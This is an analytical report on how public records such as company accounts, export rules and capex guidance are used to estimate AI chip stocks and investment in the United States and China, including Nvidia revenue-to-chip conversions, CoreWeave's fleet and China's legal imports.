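# What public records reveal about American and Chinese AI compute and investment

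## What is being counted, and who has to disclose it

Training and running large AI models takes specialised processors called AI chips. Most of the world's supply ends up in the United States or China, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which chips Chinese customers may buy. Judging whether those restrictions work requires some idea of how much AI compute (the processing capacity of these chips) each country has, and any agreement to limit compute would require the same. But neither country has a public register of its AI chips.

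AI compute is hard to count mainly because nobody has to publish the numbers. Chip designers report revenue but don't consistently report how many chips they sold, so *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, relies on estimates. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, but when ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked the four major American ones what share of their compute serves Chinese firms for its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, none would say. China's compute is even harder to count. The official total was 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), according to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that a reader cited in a comment on ChinaTalk's article. But nobody can convert that figure into a number of chips without knowing which chips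 it covers and at what numerical precision it rates them. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds, and they left China out of a chart of planned computing clusters because they had too little information.

Analysts therefore piece the totals together from documents written for other purposes, such as accounts for shareholders, customs declarations and indictments. Before adding anything up, they need to choose a unit and decide what "has" means.

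### The H100-equivalent

A plain head count of chips is nearly useless, because one chip can do more than ten times the arithmetic of another. The usual fix is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

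H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a ratio of about 0.15, so a million H20s come to about 150,000 H100e. ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s, which convert to 223,658 H100e. These figures come from Epoch AI's data, which the group often leaves unrounded to make sums slightly more accurate, but nobody knows the exact number of chips.

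The ratios below follow from the counts and conversions that ChinaTalk and Epoch AI give.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | Google | about 2.3 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| MI308X | AMD | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 |
| A100, A800 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |

The H20 also shows where the unit is inaccurate. A model answering a user produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia gave the H20 weak arithmetic and unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at this work. If that is right, a ratio of 0.15 is reasonable for training, but the ratio for serving users should be at least 1, almost seven times higher. The error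 mostly affects the figures for China, since H20s make up nearly half of its legal imports even when measured in H100e.

Estimates of Huawei's computing power may err in the other direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China by early 2026, but only when measured by rated operations per second, which the chips may not reach in practice. ChinaTalk raises the same doubt about Chinese chips in general. There is no particular reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

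### Located, owned and used

A chip can count toward a country's total because it is located there, because one of the country's companies owns it, or because one of its companies uses it. These criteria often give different answers. For example, ChinaTalk associates a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Oracle, an American cloud company. If Oracle owns a chip there and ByteDance rents it, the chip counts as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

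Published figures define a country's compute differently. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to work out shares by location. It finds that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts by ownership and assigns rented compute to the cloud company that provides it. Its "China" category covers only what mainland companies bought through official channels, and smuggled chips are in a separate category that the reader has to switch on. ChinaTalk counts both the chips inside China and those that Chinese companies use remotely abroad, which make up more than a third of its total. The gap between ChinaTalk's figure and Epoch AI's ownership figure comes mostly from these different definitions.

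For American compute, the choice of what to count matters more when comparing companies than when comparing countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the "hyperscalers") owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but some of their data centers are overseas. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable models, own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest, mainly from those same companies. Even "Google's compute" is ambiguous, because Google splits its chips between its own AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use.

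Which meaning is best depends on the question. Location matters most for inspectors and for controls on shipping. The models a company can train depend more closely on the compute it uses.

Compute counts also differ in whether they measure the stock, which is everything held on a given date, or the flow, which is what companies buy or make in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth kept to that rate, the latest year's sales would make up 60% of everything ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the latest two years' sales 84%. A world total that is one year old would then be too low by a factor of 2.5. Because old chips would make up so little of the total, analysts can leave worn-out chips in the count with little error.

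A chip can be counted as sold before it is in use. Nvidia and its competitors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Epoch AI notes that the servers still have to reach the final buyer, and that installing them can take weeks or months more.

### Who has to publish what

Companies with listed shares must publish accounts. In the United States they file annual and interim reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Shanghai requires quarterly reports, while Hong Kong requires only half-yearly and annual ones. The accounts reliably include revenue, profit and capital expenditure (what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers), but they only occasionally include chip counts.

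Disclosures by publicly listed companies can make chip sales easier to estimate. ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal imports because the companies that sell to China, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, are publicly listed. Nvidia has also released totals for two generations of its chips, Hopper and Blackwell. But Epoch AI is least sure about the Trainium chips of Amazon, also a listed American company, because it has to rely on indirect evidence for them.

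A company that wants to go public has to publish a prospectus, which can reveal more than its later accounts. Several smaller Chinese chip designers were preparing to go public when ChinaTalk made its estimate, and ChinaTalk expected their prospectuses to show revenue and shipments more clearly.

Unlisted companies have to disclose much less, and some of the most important companies are unlisted. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, is owned by its employees, and its annual report gives revenue only by broad division. ByteDance publishes even less, so outsiders depend on leaks. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) relied on unnamed sources for the company's spending plans. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* based its report of a buyback of up to $6 billion on a letter to shareholders that reporters had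 seen. ByteDance would have to disclose more about its cloud business if it listed that business separately, but the head of the business said in June 2026 that he knew of no such plan, according to Caijing's *火山引擎总裁否认拆分上市* (2026).

The American developers, by contrast, are moving toward public listings. OpenAI filed confidentially to list in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In a confidential filing, the SEC reviews a draft before investors see anything. Anthropic had disclosed on June 1 that it was also moving toward a share offering, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), and in October Fortune reported on the contents of Anthropic's filing. Since both companies rent most of their compute, their accounts should show more about rental bills than about chips.

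### The export rules, 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules on which chips may go to China. These rules affect the count because permitted sales appear in the seller's accounts, while banned chips can reach China only by smuggling.

| Date | What changed | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts chips by arithmetic performance and network bandwidth | A100 sales end; Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
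| October 2023 | US tightens the limit on arithmetic performance | A800 and H800 sales end; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | US controls reach the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| January 2026 | US begins to review H200 applications one by one | H200 becomes available to approved Chinese buyers |
| August 2026 | First reported deliveries under China's own import licences | About 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent |
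| November 2026 | Nvidia halts licensed shipments; US restricts remote access | H200, and advanced chips in data centers abroad |

The early rules led Nvidia to make the A800, H800 and H20 for China, which incidentally helps analysts estimate how many chips went there. ChinaTalk is more confident about these chips than about the A100, which sold worldwide, because estimating how many A100s went to China means guessing China's share of sales.

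China's own limits on the H200 became as important as America's. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each buyer's American licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

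On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200. Earlier in November Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until Beijing approved their entry.

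Those two numbers are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Earlier sales can't easily explain the gap if Kessler was right in July. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the revenue or had booked it under another country, or perhaps the Reuters figure is too high. The Hong Kong chips also raise again the question of which chips count as being in China, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but the chips still need Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

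Two days after Kress spoke, a US rule on remote access took effect. Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced chips in a foreign data center legally, as Epoch AI noted in its work on smuggling. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centers that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, unless the buyer is American-owned.

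### How analysts express their doubt

Most of the estimates come with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For chip sales, Epoch AI's intervals mostly run from about two-thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times it. The range is a judgment and covers only the sources of uncertainty that the estimator thought to include.

Many of these ranges come from Monte Carlo simulations. The estimator assigns each uncertain input a spread of plausible values, and a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the total. ChinaTalk's simulation of smuggling did this 200,000 times. The median total becomes the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles become the ends of the range.

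Epoch AI warns that even when the estimated ranges for two companies' Nvidia chips overlap, the company with the lower estimate may have no realistic chance of being ahead. Much of the width of each range may come from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and a higher total would raise both companies' figures together.

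## Chip sales worked out from company accounts

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia sells by dividing Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue by a typical price per chip. Since Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, any error in the calculation carries over into most estimates of what American companies own and what China has bought legally.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports revenue for its Data Center division, which excludes gaming and car chips, and splits that revenue into networking and compute. Networking covers the switches and cables that connect chips. Compute makes up 80–85% of the division's revenue and comes mostly from AI chips, which Nvidia calls GPUs (graphics processing units). It also includes a little software and cloud revenue, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware.

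The next step is to split the revenue by chip model. Nvidia doesn't consistently report this split, but its executives disclose a lot about it on earnings calls. For example, they said the Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Where they give no figure, Epoch AI estimates the share or simplifies. It counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade chip, as zero, and combines the H100 with the H200, a later version with more memory.

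Dividing each model's revenue by its estimated price gives a number of chips, and multiplying by the ratios in the previous section gives H100e.

Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, serves as an example. Epoch AI works quarter by quarter and with ranges, but this example treats the year as a whole and uses the midpoint of each range. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Taking off 3% for software and cloud leaves $99.2 billion. The H20 brought in about 13% of compute revenue, or $13.3 billion, and Blackwell brought in $11 billion. The remaining $74.9 billion must have come from H100s and H200s.

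| Chips | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $74.9 billion | $28,200 | 2.66 million | 2.66 million |
| H20 | $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1.09 million | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.74 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.05 million | 3.56 million |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.7 million for 2024. H20s made up more than a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold that year but less than 5% of the compute.

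Price is the least reliable input. Epoch AI's range for the H100 and H200 in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, so the same $74.9 billion could have bought between 2.3 million and 3.0 million chips. Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for these chips, and reported prices vary. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts generally put the H100 between $25,000 and $40,000, while SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, said in September that it was selling for $20,000 to $23,000.

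Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up chips and servers. By one estimate, a complete server with eight H100s sold for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most of the servers. If Nvidia sold mostly complete servers, its revenue per chip would be well above the chip's price. According to a 2023 article, Nvidia's own H100 servers made up 20% of its data center revenue. Epoch AI concludes from this that parts other than GPUs made up less than 10% of that revenue, and it widened its price ranges to allow for them.

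When nobody has reported a chip's price, one can sometimes estimate it from the cost of its parts. The H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, and that memory costs $10–20 per gigabyte, so the H200 costs Nvidia about $1,000 more to make. If Nvidia keeps its usual gross margin of about 75%, the buyer pays about $4,000 more. That is a reasonable guess, but Nvidia may well set a different margin on a mid-generation upgrade.

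The method works less directly for companies that design chips for their own use. Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), never appear as sales in Google's accounts, but Google buys them from the chip designer Broadcom, whose executives discuss its AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from those remarks, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's margin. It estimates that Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and received roughly 2 million. That is a little over $6,000 each, about a quarter of the price of an H100, so analysts can't use one price per chip to convert every company's spending into compute.

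### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. He counted the two pieces of silicon inside each Blackwell package separately, so his figure equals 3 million Blackwell GPUs as normally counted. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period.

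The two totals, 6.84 million and 7 million, are about 2% apart, but the model's count is too high for the weaker chips and too low for the stronger ones. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, Huang's numbers come to 11.5 million H100e and the model's to about 10.7 million, which is 7% lower.

The Hopper estimate's closeness to Huang's figure is only limited evidence that the model is accurate, because Epoch AI took his figure into account when it set its prices. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. That would be about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, which is too many to round to 4 million, but 4.2 million at $30,000 each. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, partly because of Huang's statement and partly to allow for servers.

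Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate for it was 15% too low. Rounding can't explain the gap, since 2.5 million GPUs would have contained 5 million pieces of silicon, not 6 million. Epoch AI says the model may assign some Blackwell revenue to Hopper or use Blackwell prices that are too high, but leaves the question open. The 15% error is still small compared with the uncertainty ranges Epoch AI gives for most chip sales, so the check supports the method for Nvidia's totals.

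### From chips to owners

Nvidia's annual report gives the share of revenue from each of its largest direct customers but doesn't name them. Two of them made up 22% and 14% of revenue in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Direct customers are often manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so the percentages reveal little about which companies, such as Microsoft or Meta, end up with the chips.

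Epoch AI relies instead on what Nvidia says about final customers. Through 2025 Nvidia generally attributed about half of its Data Center revenue to large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia's chip counts imply about 18%. Data Center revenue was about 88% of the total in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% of total revenue is roughly 21% of Data Center revenue. The same arithmetic gives Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

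Capital expenditure (capex) then serves as a rough check, although companies don't say how much of it they spend on chips. Meta's capex grew fast in 2025, presumably because of AI. If Meta had kept buying 11% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia's share of Meta's capex would have fallen that year. Epoch AI thought that unlikely, so it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's output to about 13%. The check works much less well for Google and Amazon, because both spend heavily on chips they design themselves and Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses.

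A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers get a discount. If the hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price would suggest, by a factor of

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Assuming hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 5–10% discount, Epoch AI raises their chip counts by a factor of between 1.03 and 1.06. It also excludes China-only models like the H20 from their purchases, since hyperscalers have no reason to buy these chips.

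By this method, the five hyperscalers own around 60% of all Nvidia compute. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has at least 3%, a figure based on the capacity of its data centers rather than on company accounts. Roughly a quarter belongs to owners whose shares Epoch AI can't separate, mostly smaller cloud companies. Some of these belong to national projects outside the United States. Nvidia markets such projects as "sovereign AI", and they brought in 15% of its Data Center revenue in 2025.

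The shares for individual companies are less certain than the 60% figure. The analysts made their estimates in 2024 and early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. Most of each company's estimated compute therefore depends on shares that Epoch AI carried forward from those estimates and adjusted by judgment. Direct evidence is rare. Meta announced in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 12.5% of the estimated total, but it never confirmed that it did.

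There is even less evidence about who buys AMD's chips. Epoch AI has only one set of figures, from Omdia, covering one chip in one year. They show Meta buying about 50% and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI treats these as high-end estimates and uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share in 2025.

Custom chips used to be easy to assign to an owner, because Google owned every TPU and rented them out. That changed when Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts this into about 600,000 chips, at 1,700 watts each. If the deliveries go to plan, Anthropic will own 10–20% of that year's TPUs, so it would be wrong to count them all as Google's.

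### CoreWeave's chips and megawatts

The best-documented owner is CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. It does little besides rent out AI chips, and its March 2025 prospectus gave the number of GPUs it was running and the power capacity of its data centers.

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
| 2025 | not disclosed | 850 MW |

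CoreWeave's prospectus shows that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of power during 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all of the new chips were H100s and H200s, which draw up to 700 watts each. The rest goes to other equipment in and around the server. The prospectus confirms Epoch AI's separate estimate of 1,454 watts, which Epoch AI worked out from server specifications and uses for many other data centers.

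CoreWeave published its power capacity for each quarter of 2025 but no chip counts, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the power capacity. It estimated that Nvidia's newer chips need more power, at 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 watts for a B300. It assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a delay, which shrank from about three months to about five weeks over the year. On that basis, the 490 megawatts CoreWeave added during the year correspond to about 247,000 more GPUs, bringing the total running at the end of 2025 to 497,000. This is equivalent to 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

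CoreWeave's estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 if customers rented 80% of the chips at any time and paid $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a Blackwell. The company's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. As another check on the fleet's size, Epoch AI applied its estimate for a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, about 864 H100e per megawatt, to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts and got 734,000 H100e.

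Epoch AI counts that as agreement, and for most purposes it is. But 734,000 is below the 90% interval, which suggests that the interval is too narrow. The simulation varied Nvidia's sales of each chip, the installation delay and the power that Blackwell chips need. It did not vary the assumption that CoreWeave buys the same mix of chips as everyone else, though a company that got Blackwells early or late would have a noticeably different fleet.

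Epoch AI also adds chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on, for a total of about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. Its write-up puts the number of these chips at 79,000, but adding that to the 497,000 already counted would give 576,000. If the total is right, CoreWeave had only about 23,000 chips not yet switched on.

### Checking a reported order against prices

Chip prices also help in judging press reports, which often give the total spending and the number of chips. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the Abilene campus, which serves OpenAI. That works out to $100,000 for each GB200, a Blackwell chip that comes in a rack with Nvidia's own central processors.

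That figure is too high. Epoch AI points out that racks of GB200s typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking, so 400,000 GPUs should cost about $20 billion. The report is also hard to reconcile with Oracle's accounts, which show total capex of about $35 billion for the four quarters through November 2025, when Abilene was only one of its projects.

Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion may include a later expansion of the site, or buildings and other non-computer costs. Another possibility is that the name "GB200" caused confusion, because Nvidia also uses it for a module with two GPUs. At $50,000 per GPU, 400,000 of these modules would cost exactly $40 billion. But they would need about 1.7 gigawatts of IT power, nearly three times what Epoch AI thinks Abilene had in March 2026, so this explanation works only if the report described a much larger site.

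An earlier report implies a more plausible price. By August 2024 Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each, which is in the middle of the price range that Epoch AI uses. But an order shows only what a company plans to have. By September 2025, months after the Financial Times report, Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwells, and the 400,000-chip phase was still unfinished in April 2026.

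### What China has bought legally

American companies' accounts cover much of China's stock of AI chips, because Nvidia and AMD sold nearly all the foreign chips that China bought legally. When a chip was made only for China, nearly all the revenue from it came from Chinese buyers.

AMD's chip sales are the simplest to work out. The company disclosed $390 million of sales to China in 2025 from the MI308X, its counterpart to the H20. Epoch AI assumes a price of $12,000 per chip, which gives 32,500 chips.

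The fiscal 2025 example above gave 1.09 million H20s. For the following quarter, the last before the ban, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion, which adds 404,000 chips at $11,400 each. The total of 1.49 million is almost exactly ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,495,352, but the match doesn't confirm the number, because ChinaTalk took its estimate from Epoch AI and the inputs here are also Epoch AI's. With the lowest and highest prices that Epoch AI considers plausible, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 1.8 million. Reuters reported a separate analysts' estimate of about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion.

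Nvidia has never published revenue for the A800 or H800. Epoch AI infers their sales from China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue, which was about 19% while the chips were legal to sell there. For the A100, it assumes that Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of the total.

The table rounds the figures that ChinaTalk gives.

| Chip | Legal sales to China | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
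|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | until October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | assumed share of world sales |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 | assumed share of world sales |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | China's share of data center revenue |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | China's share of data center revenue |
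| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | revenue from the chip |
| AMD MI308X | 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 | revenue from the chip |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 | |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e and attributes most of its width to the A100. It says the A100 figure covers the two years after the chip's release in 2020, but the data come from Epoch AI, which counts Nvidia chips only from 2022. The A100s that China bought in 2020 and 2021 may therefore be missing. Any omission probably doesn't change the total much, because Nvidia sold far fewer AI chips then and an A100 counts as only about a third of an H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia chips alone since 2022 is 400,000 H100e.

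These totals leave out smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones. They also predate the H200 deliveries of 2026 and any AMD sales this year. When ChinaTalk made its count, AMD had a pending order from Alibaba for the MI308X and unconfirmed Chinese orders for the more powerful MI325X.

### Why revenue by country misleads

Nvidia's accounts also divide revenue by country, but they assigned it to the place where Nvidia sent the bill rather than where it shipped the chips. For fiscal 2025 they showed $23.7 billion from Singapore, which was 18% of Nvidia's revenue and more than came from China, according to the chart site Voronoi (2025). Many international companies handle their invoices in Singapore, and Nvidia said that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there.

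The large figure nevertheless raised suspicions that Singapore was a route for banned chips into China. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, replied that products physically delivered to the country brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). By his account, most of the $23.7 billion of goods went elsewhere, but billing addresses don't show where.

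In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia began assigning revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters. The Singapore figures rule out The Energy Mag's description of the old basis as shipping destination. Nvidia also restated earlier years, so sales for those years are available on both bases. The headquarters-based figures below come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of part of Nvidia's annual report.

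| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | included in "other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The change moved about $27 billion out of the figures for Singapore and the smaller countries, with a net $16 billion going to the United States and $8 billion to China. So companies based in China were buying considerably more from Nvidia than the billing figures showed, and were billed for some of it elsewhere. Some of those purchases could be for data centers abroad, or for servers that a Chinese manufacturer sells to foreign customers.

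A buyer's headquarters is no better a guide to where the chips go. Nvidia notes that the final customer and the shipping address may both be in a different country. Companies based in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, mostly because they build servers for others. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its Data Center revenue from these companies was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

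For China, the same year's figure was $19.7 billion. Nvidia reported only $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the one quarter of that year before the ban, enough for about 400,000 chips. The other $15 billion must be mostly gaming cards, networking and other products, or chips that Chinese companies bought for use or resale outside China. The accounts don't show how much came from each. Dividing the full $19.7 billion by the price of an H20 gives 1.7 million chips, which overstates H20 sales.

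### The H200 in Nvidia's 2026 accounts

Nvidia reports on its licensed H200 sales, which should have made them easy to follow. In its results for the quarter that ended in April 2026, the company assumed no Data Center compute revenue from China in the following quarter. It made the same assumption in August, even though the first chips had shipped by then, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

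Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in Data Center revenue it reported for those three months. Epoch AI estimated that Hopper chips cost $22,000 to $30,000 each in 2025. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 109,000 chips, each counting as about one H100e. That one quarter would have added roughly a fifth to everything China had legally bought before.

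The real number may be lower. H200s bound for China first pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them, and Nvidia may have raised its price to cover the tariff. It is also unclear how many of these chips are in mainland China. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If there were fewer than eight such companies, some of the revenue probably came from chips still in Hong Kong.

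Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 again excludes Data Center compute sales to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). After August, that exclusion alone is weaker evidence that Nvidia will sell none there than Kress's statement that shipments had stopped.

Nvidia's full quarterly report, which would normally include revenue by region, is late. On December 4 the company told the SEC that it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"* (2026). Nvidia said it had found no resulting errors in its published financial statements, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). If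 that holds, the chip counts above are unaffected. Until the report appears, the $2.4 billion figure is based on Kress's remarks on the earnings call.

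## Capital spending by American and Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Besides Nvidia's reported chip revenue, public records include its customers' spending. Every listed hyperscaler publishes its capital expenditure (capex) within weeks of the end of a quarter, so capex figures include purchases that nobody has reported separately. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). But capex also covers a great deal besides chips, and companies like these don't report separately how much goes to AI, let alone to AI chips.

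### What the companies spend and plan to spend

The first four figures below are the companies' own forecasts ("guidance"), which Fitzgerald collected. Oracle's figure is from Epoch AI, and Alibaba's is from congressional testimony by Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution.

| Company | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 2026 | guidance, October 2026 |
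| Google | $195–205 billion | 2026 | guidance, October 2026 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 2026, or a financial year | guidance, October 2026 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2026 | guidance, October 2026 |
| Oracle | about $35 billion | four quarters to November 2025 | reported |
| Alibaba | over $53 billion | three years | AI investment plan |

Alibaba's three-year plan averages about $18 billion a year. Between July and September 2026 alone, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, more than the plan's three-year total, and Google spent $51.4 billion, almost as much as that total. The comparison is a little unfair to Alibaba, because its plan covers only AI while the American figures cover all capital spending. Alibaba may also end up spending more, since Chan's source is a September 2025 Bloomberg report that the company would exceed an earlier plan.

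Chan compares Alibaba with Microsoft, which he says spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. But the Microsoft blog post he links to is from January 3, 2025, so the $80 billion was planned spending. Microsoft's total capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion, according to Epoch AI.

The only evidence for ByteDance is Feng's press report that the company had raised its 2026 capital spending plans by at least 25%. Outsiders won't be able to check that against published accounts after the year ends.

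The four American companies' guidance adds up to $720–740 billion, but that total seems to mix definitions of capital spending. They had spent about $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their guidance, Google would have to spend another $63–73 billion by the end of December and Meta another $49–59 billion. That would leave about $93 billion for Amazon and Microsoft, about 25% less than the roughly $124 billion they spent in the previous quarter. Such a sudden cut seems unlikely, especially as Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

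More likely, the guidance and the quarterly figures measure different things. Amazon's guidance is for "cash" capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure includes finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its guidance may cover a different twelve months.

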